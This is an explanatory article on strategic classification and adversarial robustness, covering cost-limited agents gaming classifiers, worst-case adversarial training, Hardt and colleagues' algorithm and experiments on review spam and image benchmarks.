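# Strategic classification and performative prediction as models of attackers limited by cost

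## How a classifier can be gamed at a price

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers facing people who can change their data, at a cost, to get the decision they want. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that sorts new cases into categories, such as loan applications into "grant" or "refuse" and emails into "spam" or "not spam". Performative prediction studies the more general case where using a model changes the data on which people later judge it. Both fields are closely related to adversarial robustness, the effort to build classifiers that still work when an attacker tampers with their inputs. Work on adversarial robustness usually assumes that the attacker benefits from any mistake, whereas a strategic opponent seeks a particular benefit and bears a cost to get it.

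*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the source of the field's standard model, gives a stylised example. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could in theory predict success by counting the books. But books are cheap, so once parents learn that the number matters, they can buy books that nobody will read, and the count stops predicting success.

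### The parts of the model

A classifier sees a case through its features, such as a test score, a number of books or the words in an email. Write x for the features of one case. The case also has a true label, here "qualified" or "unqualified", which the classifier f cannot observe and has to guess from x. Behind the case stands an agent, the person or organisation whose case it is, who may replace x with other features z before the decision falls. A cost function c(x, z) gives the price of doing so, in money or effort, and leaving x alone costs nothing. If acceptance is worth g to the agent, the agent's best response is the z that maximises

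g · 1[f(z) = accept] − c(x, z),

where the bracketed term equals 1 if f accepts z and 0 otherwise.

For a yes-or-no decision, the formula reduces to a simple rule. An agent whom f already accepts does nothing. Any other agent finds the lowest-cost z that f would accept and moves there if the cost is below g. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected agent moves if the cost is under 2. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same rule but replaces the 2 with a general gain u.

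Hardt and colleagues model classification as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other reacts to it. The players are Jury, who publishes a classifier f, and Contestant, who sees f and alters its features in response. Jury wants f's output on the altered features to match the true label of the original ones. The strategic accuracy of f is the share of cases in which the two match, and it can be well below f's accuracy on its training data. The model assumes that decision-makers reveal their classifier in advance and that agents make the lowest-cost change that gets them a positive classification. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) describes both assumptions as usual in earlier work.

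In this model, nothing the agent does changes the true label, so gaming means improving the features without improving the underlying quality. A student who raises a grade average by taking easier classes is gaming, while one who learns more has improved. Retaking an entrance exam could be either. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) belongs to a line of work that lets the label change along with the features, but the classical model treats every change as manipulation, and so does the example that follows.

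### A cut-off, worked through

Suppose a college admits applicants based on one test score, a whole number from 0 to 100. Only applicants whose honest score is at least 60 are qualified. Admission is worth 10 to every applicant, and each extra point costs 1, perhaps for tutoring that teaches nothing but the test. An applicant who would break even buys the points.

The obvious cut-off is 60, which makes no mistakes on honest scores. But applicants below 60 can buy the points they need. Someone at 59 buys one point, and someone at 50 spends the full 10. For anyone below 50, reaching 60 would cost more than admission is worth. The college therefore admits everybody from 50 up, and if equal numbers of applicants start at each score, about a tenth of its decisions are wrong.

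Setting the cut-off at 70, ten points above the intended standard of 60, repairs this. An applicant who starts at 60 can just manage the ten extra points, but one who starts at 59 can't manage eleven. A reported 70 therefore means the applicant started at 60 or higher. Everyone from 60 up gets in, everyone below stays out, and strategic accuracy is perfect again.

Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 makes some qualified applicants pay, though. The unqualified applicants, who were the only ones buying points when the cut-off was 60, now buy none. But applicants with honest scores from 60 to 69 pay between 1 and 10 each for a place they already deserved, and the applicant at exactly 60 pays the full value of admission. The expected cost to qualified people is called the social burden.

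The outcome for that applicant depends on how ties are treated. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent Contestant stays put. Under that assumption, the applicant at 60 would not pay 10 for something worth 10, and the college would have to set the bar at 69. The argument is otherwise the same.

A college that does not reason ahead might instead refit its cut-off each year to the scores it received and the students who turned out to be qualified. After a year at 60, its data contain nobody between 50 and 59 and a large group at exactly 60, ten in eleven of them unqualified. The best cut-off for those data is 61, so the next year's applicants aim for 61 and the group forms there. The cut-off rises one point a year until it reaches 65. By then the group contains unqualified applicants who started at 55 to 59 and slightly more qualified ones who started at 60 to 65, so rejecting the whole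 group would add more errors than it removed. The cut-off therefore stays at 65 and half of the original errors remain, though a cut-off of 70 would have removed them all.

The example so far assumes that every applicant pays the same price per point. Suppose instead that some pay only 0.5 a point because their families already employ a tutor, so they can afford twenty points. The college needs a cut-off of 80 to keep out the unqualified applicants in this group, but a cut-off of 70 to admit the qualified applicants who pay full price. A cut-off of 70 wrongly admits half-price applicants who started between 50 and 59, while a cut-off of 80 wrongly rejects full-price applicants who started between 60 and 69. If a fifth of applicants pay half price, a cut-off of 70 gets about 2% of decisions wrong and a cut-off of 80 about 8%. If four-fifths do, the error rates are about 8% and 2%. The college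 therefore has to know how costs vary among its applicants to choose the better cut-off, and either one will admit some applicants and reject others who are equally good because they pay different prices.

### The region an opponent can reach

Research on adversarial robustness begins from a different picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to make a classifier err. In a well-known illustration, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda leads a neural network to label it a gibbon. The perturbation budget is the limit on the change. Most often it is a distance ε: the attacker may move x to any z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, which is to say anywhere in a ball around x, paying nothing inside the ball and having no way out of it. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, write the defender's task as

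min over f of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(y, f(x + δ)) ],

where Δ is the set of changes that the budget allows and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The defender looks for the classifier with the lowest average error when every input has shifted to the worst spot within reach.

In the strategic model, a rational agent at x moves to a point z only if the cost c(x, z) is below the gain g, which limits the agent to a region around x. If the cost is a price p per unit of distance, this region is a ball of radius g/p. The radius plays the same role as ε in adversarial robustness, and doubling the gain increases it by as much as halving the price. In the college example, the radius is 10 for most applicants and 20 for those with a tutor.

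*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) uses this likeness to put strategic and adversarial classification in a single model. The model gives each person a number r for how strongly they prefer the label +1 to the label −1, which is negative if they prefer −1. In the paper's example of Covid-19 testing, people who could work from home often wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without paid leave wanted to avoid one because they feared losing wages. If r is 0 for everyone, nobody changes their features and the problem is ordinary classification. If r is 1 for everyone, they all want acceptance, as in the model of Hardt and colleagues. In the adversarial case, r can be 1 or −1 and everyone prefers the opposite of their true label; the budget is then the region of points that cost at most 1 to reach.

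The two fields can set the same limit on how far an opponent can move a data point and still make different assumptions about where the opponent moves it. In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) limit both strategic and fully adversarial agents to a ball of the same radius δ. A strategic agent picks the point in the ball that serves him best, while a fully adversarial one would pick the point that maximises the learner's loss. They argue that students and spammers are strategic agents, because neither wants to damage the classifier for its own sake.

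The college example shows how much the number of wrong decisions depends on what applicants want. If every applicant can change their score by up to ten points but wants the college to decide wrongly, unqualified applicants still push their scores up, while qualified ones now push theirs down, which no real applicant would do. The table shows how many of the 101 possible honest scores lead to a wrong decision.

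| Cut-off | Wants admission, pays 1 a point | Wants admission, pays 0.5 a point | Wants any error, reach of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 65 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Raising the cut-off works when everyone pushes their scores in the same direction. Against an opponent who pushes scores both up and down, it only trades one kind of error for the other, and no cut-off brings the total below 20. A college that planned for that opponent would conclude that a fifth of its decisions were bound to be wrong, even though it could get every decision right with its actual applicants if they all paid full price. Hardt and colleagues object on similar grounds to the zero-sum assumption, under which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because both sides are better off when a good student gets into a good college.

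A budget matches a cost exactly only when the prize is all or nothing. If an agent values some outcomes more than others, each outcome has its own radius, and a single ε cannot represent them all. Behaviour inside the region also differs. An agent whose cost rises with the size of the change stops at the first z that f accepts, which is why agents cluster exactly at the cut-off. An attacker who can move freely within a budget has no reason to stop there. It therefore helps to describe an opponent's capabilities separately from its goals, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, does in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

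### Origins

Economists encountered this problem decades before computer scientists did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to use it to control events (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). A year later Robert Lucas described a mechanism, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An economic model summarises how people make decisions, and those decisions depend on the policy in force, so a new policy changes the model that the government used to choose it. For instance, a temporary income-tax surcharge immediately raises the share of disposable income that people spend, which makes forecasts based on their earlier habits wrong. Lucas added that outsiders can hope to predict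 the response only if policy follows a rule that people know and understand, which is close to the reason for letting the classifier move first. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, predicts that machine learning will have to relearn these lessons.

In computer science, the subject grew out of spam filtering. Spammers had learned to beat filters by adding innocent words to a message or breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) assigned a cost to each change and assumed that a spammer keeps the total cost below the gain from getting through, since an advertisement disguised too heavily no longer sells anything. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modelled the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the filter moves first. They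 argued that a defence against the worst case can be too pessimistic, because a fraudster's goal of profit is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam and sparing honest mail. Hardt and colleagues extended the idea from spam to decisions about people, such as school admissions, and found efficient learning methods for separable costs, which have separate terms for the starting point and the destination.

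Researchers now model such an opponent in four competing ways. The worst-case view assumes an attacker who gains from any error and can change the input in any way within a budget. In the strategic view, the agent wants one outcome and incurs a cost to reach it, and the best classifier is the one that performs best after the agent has responded. The incentive view aims to make manipulation cost agents more than they gain from it, so that they have no reason to attempt it. The performative view replaces the individual agent with what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a distribution map, a function that assigns to every model the data its deployment would produce.

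## The worst-case view: the attacker wants any error

A defender who plans for the worst case makes no guess about what the attacker is after. Before 2017, researchers mostly built defences against particular known attacks, and nobody could be sure that a new attack would not get round them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed starting from the other end. The defender first writes down every change that an attacker is allowed to make, and then looks for a classifier that none of those changes can fool. Their objective is

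min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

This is the worst-case objective from the previous section in a form that suits neural networks. The parameters θ are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network f_θ behaves. The loss L now rises smoothly, rather than jumping from 0 to 1, as the network puts less probability on the correct label y. It therefore shows whether a small change to an image brings the network closer to a mistake.

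The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging change, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing θ. The attacker moves second and knows θ, just as Contestant sees Jury's classifier in the strategic model. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

### Adversarial training

For a linear classifier, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Suppose the classifier accepts x when the weighted sum w·x + b is positive, and the attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. The worst attack on an accepted case lowers each feature with a positive weight and raises each one with a negative weight. This reduces the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), where d is the number of features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so shifts too faint to see can add up to a large change in the sum.

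Neural networks have no such formula, and adversarial training approximates the worst attack by trial. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version. Their budget is 8/255, which means that each colour value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 8 levels. Training repeats these steps:

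1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. Move every value 2 levels in the harmful direction, then pull back any that is now more than 8 levels from where it started. Do this ten times.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce its loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
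4. Move on to the next batch and compute new attacks, because the network has changed.

In symbols, each move in the attack is

δ ← proj_Δ( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)) ),

where α is the step size and proj_Δ pulls the change back inside the budget. The ten moves make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also give some weight to the network's performance on unaltered images, since training on attacked images alone would sacrifice more of it.

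Ten moves might miss the worst change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of images and restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each. For each image, the attacks ended at many different altered versions, but their losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that a network trained to withstand this attack would withstand any other attack that relies on gradients. These experiments do not rule out a rare, more damaging change that gradients fail to find.

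### Why plan for every error

The main argument for the worst-case view is that a classifier protected against every error is also protected against attackers with narrower goals. Ehrenberg and colleagues explain why, although they favour modelling the attacker's incentives. Let u(y, ŷ) be the value, between 0 and 1, that an attacker places on having a case with true label y classified as ŷ. The attacker chooses the change δ_u in Δ with the highest value. An attacker who wants any error is the special case in which u is 1 for every wrong label and 0 for the right one.

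Whatever u is, the chosen change δ_u still belongs to Δ. It therefore can't do more damage than the most damaging change in Δ:

ℓ(y, f(x + δ_u)) ≤ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(y, f(x + δ)).

Here ℓ is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaging over all cases shows that the error rate against any goal is at most the worst-case error rate. A road-sign classifier with 70% worst-case accuracy will misclassify at most 30% of cases when the attacker only wants stop signs to pass for yield signs. The defender does not have to know this goal or predict the goals of later attackers. The inequality also covers the attacker who wants any error, so minimising worst-case error amounts to minimising error against the most harmful u.

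The inequality limits the damage, but it does not show that the classifier is the best one against the actual attacker. In the college example, a college that plans for the worst case has no reason to prefer a cut-off of 70 to one of 60, although only 70 gets every decision right when applicants want admission and bear the full cost. Ehrenberg and colleagues call worst-case training unnecessarily conservative for similar reasons, and they tested this claim by training image classifiers against opponents with narrower goals.

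The record of earlier defences supports caution. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that turned out weaker than first reported when other researchers attacked them again. A defender who ignores certain errors because nobody seems to want them takes a similar risk, since an attacker who learns which errors are ignored may find a use for them.

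### How robust image classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports two figures for each model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a standard set of attacks alters the images within the budget. Most work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, and ImageNet has a thousand categories and larger pictures. The ImageNet figures below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

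| Model | Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, top of the leaderboard | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top of the leaderboard | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Most robust model | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

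So a good classifier gets every attacked image wrong without adversarial training, while the best adversarially trained one gets about three in four right. Progress has been slow for such a simple task. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing power helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching 90% with current methods would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years. When Bunzel made his comparison in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024.

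Nearly all these figures show that known attacks failed, which is weaker than a proof that no attack exists. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is proven to resist every allowed change, but on only 32.24% of images, and its clean accuracy is 44.73%. The ImageNet figure may also be a little high, because the same method, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under the standard attacks but 73.10% after a different attack.

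Robustness also reduces clean accuracy, by more than the leaderboard suggests. The top robust model on CIFAR-10 is about one point behind the ordinary model listed beside it, but the best ordinary models reach 99.5%. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of robust models averaged 7.59 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points lower on ImageNet than that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Vassilev, in a presentation for NIST, concludes that no system can maximise both robustness and accuracy, so organisations must decide which matters more to them.

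That decision depends on how often attacks happen. If ordinary models fail on every attacked image, the best one on CIFAR-10 still makes fewer mistakes overall than the top robust model unless attackers supply more than about 7% of the images. On ImageNet, where the best ordinary model reaches 91% accuracy, the threshold is about 16%. Few systems face attacks on that scale. A supporter of worst-case training can reply that attackers pick the moments when a mistake does most harm, so one attacked image may matter more than a hundred accidental errors. That may well be true, but it relies on an assumption about what attackers want, which the worst-case view was supposed to avoid.

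### The budget as a cost function

A perturbation budget is itself a cost model, although its users seldom describe it as one. It corresponds to the cost function

c(x, z) = 0 if ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, and infinite otherwise.

Real attackers seldom face limits like these. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers who send advertisements as images design them from scratch, so there is no original x from which to measure a distance.

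Sometimes the budget even treats the harder of two attacks as the easier one. Researchers often justify work on small changes with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Producing such a sign takes skill, and it may not work on the car's actual system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over, which is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always hides the sign from the classifier. The car must cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists faint changes but reads ordinary stop signs less well.

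Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it counts as a large change under the usual measures. Conversely, a change that counts as small can alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked CIFAR-10 images and estimated that about 10% of them no longer fitted their original labels. A classifier that labels such an image by its new appearance is marked wrong. The standard budget therefore excludes the cropped boxing match but allows some changes that make an image's original label incorrect.

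The protection also depends heavily on how the defender measures distance. The usual measure, ℓ∞, limits how far any single colour value may move, while ℓ1 limits the total movement and so allows large changes to a few pixels. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 robust models under several measures. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 66.5% at the standard ℓ∞ budget but only 9.1% at the standard ℓ1 budget. The size of the budget also matters, since under ordinary straight-line distance 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied.

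None of this refutes the minimax objective, which works with any set Δ. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their measure of similarity was simple and called for better ones. A defender could put cropped videos or reworded emails into Δ instead of faint noise, and the inequality that covers every goal would still hold. But Δ would then have to contain the changes that fall within real attackers' budgets, so the defender would still need to know what those changes cost, though not what the attacker's goal is.

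The worst-case view also leaves open whether anyone would want a given error. Ehrenberg and colleagues remark that being able to make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon doesn't mean anyone would want to. A saboteur gains more from making a stop sign pass for a yield sign than from making a "no left turn" sign pass for "right turn only", yet the worst-case objective gives both errors the same weight. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies that use machine learning to detect malware often assume that a determined attacker could fool the detector, and use it where attackers have little to gain by trying.

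## The strategic view: the agent wants one outcome and pays for it

A defender who knows agents' gains and costs can predict which agents will move and where. Hardt and colleagues formulated this as a learning problem. They solved it for one family of cost functions and proved that it is very hard for others.

### The payoffs

Write h(x) for the true label and Δ(x) for the features that Contestant presents in place of x. The two payoffs are then

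Jury: Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ]

Contestant: E[ f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)) ].

Jury's payoff is strategic accuracy. Contestant stands for the whole population, and the best Δ makes the best move for each agent separately. Staying rejected gives an agent a payoff of −1, and moving to an accepted point z gives 1 − c(x, z), so an agent gains by moving only when c(x, z) is less than 2. The true label does not appear in the agent's payoff, so qualified and unqualified agents make the same calculation.

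Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the highest payoff Jury could get from any classifier. They measure their algorithm against this maximum rather than perfect accuracy, which may be out of reach. In the learning version of the game, Jury knows the cost function but sees true labels only for a random sample of cases. Nobody has manipulated the features in that sample, because there was no classifier to respond to yet.

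### One number decides who gets in

A separable cost has the form

c(x, z) = max{0, c₂(z) − c₁(x)},

with the condition that every agent has at least one free option, such as staying put. In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives each set of features a value, and an agent pays only for an increase in value. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books.

Suppose an admissions office looks at books and musical instruments. A book costs 0.3 and an instrument 0.9, in units that make admission worth 2. A shop takes either in exchange at full price, so a family can swap an instrument for three books at no cost. The office has a sample of six households.

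| Household | Books | Instruments | Total value | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | no |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | yes |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 | no |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3.3 | yes |

The rule "accept anyone with two instruments or exactly five books" classifies all six households correctly if no household changes what it owns. But five books are worth only 1.5. Household 1 can buy three more books for 0.9, household 2 can swap its instrument and buy one more book for 0.3, and household 5 can sell four books. All six are then accepted, so half of the decisions are wrong.

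The main theorem generalises what went wrong here. Take any classifier f and let s be the lowest value of c₂(z) among the points that f accepts. An agent at x can get in for less than 2 exactly when

c₁(x) > s − 2.

Agents who satisfy this condition can reach the lowest-cost accepted point within their cost limit, and the others can't reach any accepted point within theirs. Nothing else about f affects who gets in. Jury can therefore replace f with the rule "accept z if c₂(z) is at least s", and the same agents will get in after responding. In the example, the rule about instruments and five books lets in the same households as a rule that accepts any household with belongings worth 1.5 or more. Jury only has to search for the best s, however complicated the possible classifiers are.

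Algorithm 1 of Hardt and colleagues carries out this search:

1. For each case in the sample, find the highest bar s that the agent could still afford to reach. Values in the example rise in steps of 0.3, so a household can afford to add at most 1.8.
2. For each of these bars, work out which cases in the sample would get in after responding, and count the wrong decisions. Include a bar that nobody can reach.
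3. Publish the bar with the fewest errors.

| Bar s | Households that get in | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 3.3 | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| 3.9 | 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 5 and 6 | 3 |
| 5.1 | 6 | 2 |
| out of reach | none | 3 |

The office announces that it will admit households with belongings worth at least 3.3. Household 3 spends 1.8 to reach that threshold, household 4 spends 1.2 and household 5 spends 0.6. Household 2 would have to spend 2.1, so it doesn't try. The one remaining error is admitting household 5, which is unqualified but richer than two of the qualified households, so no classifier can reject it while admitting those two.

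Only bars that change somebody's outcome matter, so a sample of m cases leaves m + 1 candidates. With enough cases, the error in the sample is close to the error in the population for every bar at once, so the chosen bar comes close to the strategic maximum. The proof's sample-size condition is cautious, requiring about 400,000 labelled cases to guarantee a result within ten percentage points of the maximum with 95% confidence. A search for a single threshold would normally need far fewer.

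### Why a hard concept does not make the problem hard

The guarantee holds for any h, including rules that no known algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, because Jury never has to reconstruct h. Algorithm 1 only counts how many qualified and unqualified cases fall on each side of a bar. Any finer pattern in h is useless to every classifier, since agents can cross it at no cost. Hardt and colleagues say that Contestant's changes "smooth out" the difficulty.

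However, the strategic maximum may be low. With a separable cost, features help Jury only through their cost. If qualified and unqualified agents have the same distribution of c₁(x), the best classifier does no better than giving everyone the more common label, and Algorithm 1 will come close to that result. The algorithm is most useful when the features that are costly to change are also informative.

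The cost function is also a strong assumption. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, call separability "a somewhat restrictive assumption" and note that more recent work bases the cost of a change on its length. They also point out that books stay cheap only if few parents buy them. Once everyone does, each family's purchases raise the price for the rest, and a fixed c(x, z) for each agent cannot represent this effect.

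### Several ways to pay, and general costs

Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to agents who can choose the lowest of k separable costs. Each cost has its own threshold, and Jury accepts only points that clear all k. The algorithm tries every combination of thresholds, so its running time grows as m^k, where m is the number of cases. With a thousand cases and three costs, there are about a billion combinations.

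In principle this covers every cost function on a finite population, because each one is the minimum of some set of separable cost functions. But that set may be as large as the square of the population size. Fewer functions are enough when everyone is close to one of a few reference points, because going through that point costs nearly the same as going directly.

The difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in this algorithm. A metric is a cost function that is the same in both directions and is never lower for a detour than for the direct route. Hardt and colleagues prove that for metrics in general, finding the strategic maximum to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard, where |X| is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large class of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists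 think no such methods exist. The result holds even if Jury knows everybody's true label.

In the proof, every move between different points costs either 1.5 or 2.5, which puts some points within an agent's reach and others out of it. If Jury accepts a point, everyone who can reach it gets in, qualified or not, so Jury can't decide on each point separately. Hardt and colleagues design the population so that Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only if a given logical formula has a solution, and deciding whether such formulas have solutions is a standard NP-hard problem.

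Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, consider a Jury that improves its classifier by switching the decision on one point at a time. They prove that even finding a classifier that no single switch would improve, rather than the best one, is PLS-hard. This means it is as hard as a class of local search problems for which decades of work have found no fast algorithm. The result also holds for metrics and known labels.

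Both theorems concern worst-case populations and let Jury accept any set of points. The margin in the first theorem shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem does not rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, 1% of the maximum. In practice, researchers usually restrict the classifier to a simple shape such as a straight boundary, but this doesn't always make the problem easy. Sundaram and colleagues show that minimising strategic error on the training data is NP-hard for linear classifiers when agents may want different outcomes.

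### Review spam on Apontador

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on data from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people recommend and review places. The data contain 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, and they used the 15 most informative of 60 features. A spammer could change most of these features with a few keystrokes, so the cost represents the revenue a spammer loses by changing them. An advertisement without a link or a telephone number no longer brings in customers, and one posted on the page of an unpopular place has few readers.

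| Change | Cost per unit | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing | 1 | Links, telephone numbers, email addresses, other contact details, digits, rating of the place, number of reviews of the place |
| Increasing | 1 | Followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed, two automatic scores of the text's sentiment |
| Increasing | 0.1 | Words, distinct words, capital letters, reviews posted by the user |

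These figures are deliberately rough, and the test includes deliberate mistakes on top of them. The algorithm assumed the linear cost max{0, α′·(z − x)}, where α′ is a randomly distorted version of the true prices α. The simulated spammers instead paid

(1 − ε) · max{0, α·(z − x)} + ε · ‖z − x‖².

The second term raises the cost of large changes in every direction, so the true cost function isn't separable. In one set of tests, the assumed cost vector was about 23 degrees away from the true one. The researchers also varied how much cost spammers would accept. They compared their method with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that had done well on the same data.

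The SVM did better when nobody gamed the classifier, but the paper's own method overtook it with only a small amount of gaming, even when the assumed costs of changing each feature were wrong. A hybrid did better than either over a range of conditions. It adds the SVM's weights to the assumed costs, which amounts to treating the SVM's score as one more feature that is hard to fake.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) repeated the experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* and reported lower accuracies. An ordinary linear classifier was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it and about 54% accurate when spammers responded, barely better than guessing. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when the squared term was tiny but fell quickly to 50% as the term grew. Separability makes the algorithm fast, but a moderate departure from it removed the algorithm's accuracy advantage.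 Both experiments used a formula to compute every response instead of observing real spammers.

### Training by gradient descent

Levanon and Rosenfeld replaced the search for a bar with a method that resembles adversarial training. They choose f to minimise

Σᵢ L(Δ_f(xᵢ), yᵢ, f),

the total loss on the training cases after each agent has responded to f. Adversarial training uses the most damaging change where this method uses the agent's best response.

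Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in f changes the loss, and best responses make this difficult. An agent who can only just afford to reach the boundary will travel the whole way, but if the boundary moves back slightly, the same agent stays at home. Levanon and Rosenfeld get round the jump as follows:

1. In the agent's payoff, they replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1.
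2. The curve is the sum of a part that is easy to maximise and a part that is not. They replace the difficult part with a straight line at the current guess, solve the simpler problem and repeat from the solution. Most responses settle within five rounds.
3. A solver returns the agent's destination, along with the rate at which it shifts as the classifier's weights change.
4. Gradient descent uses both to adjust the weights.

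The method works for any convex cost, such as squared distance, whether or not it is separable. On the Apontador data, it restored accuracy to about 80%, one point below the accuracy without gaming, when the squared term had a weight of at least 0.2. It also came close to the no-gaming accuracy on data about credit-card defaults and card fraud, whether the cost of changes was low or high. In a fourth test, a neural network predicted bankruptcy from the accounts of 422 firms over several periods, and each firm could alter only its latest figures. Strategic training beat ordinary training by roughly 15%.

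These results show what a defender can achieve with the right cost function, because the method was trained on the same costs that the simulated agents faced. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm did not have this advantage on Apontador. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that a classifier that makes no errors under one cost function can make many under another.

For a linear classifier whose agents pay by distance, training can skip the responses altogether. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, work out the exact response, which puts all the movers on the boundary, so their new features reveal nothing about how far they came. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) therefore introduces a "strategic hinge" loss that uses the honest features.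 If everyone wants acceptance and each unit of distance costs 1, it is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2‖w‖)},

where y is 1 for qualified cases and −1 for others. The extra 2‖w‖ is the most by which an agent can afford to raise the score w·x. An unqualified case must therefore score low enough to fail even after spending everything that acceptance is worth.

A related method starts from the worst-case view but sets the attacker's budget by what each change costs. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, study tabular data, such as payment records. They argue that the usual limit on an attack, that people should not notice the change, makes no sense for such data. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", but a fraudster knows what the switch costs. A fraudulent payment of $2,000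 is also worth more effort than one of $200.

Their training method gives each case its own budget,

ε(x) = g(x) − τ,

where g(x) is what the attacker would gain from that case and τ is the lowest profit worth the trouble. Finding the cheapest real attack on one record can take thousands of queries to the model, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues therefore let categories blend into one another, so that a phone can be part Android and part iPhone. They then run the gradient steps of ordinary adversarial training, with each feature weighted by its price. The blended attacks include every real one, so the defender prepares for somewhat more than an attacker can do.

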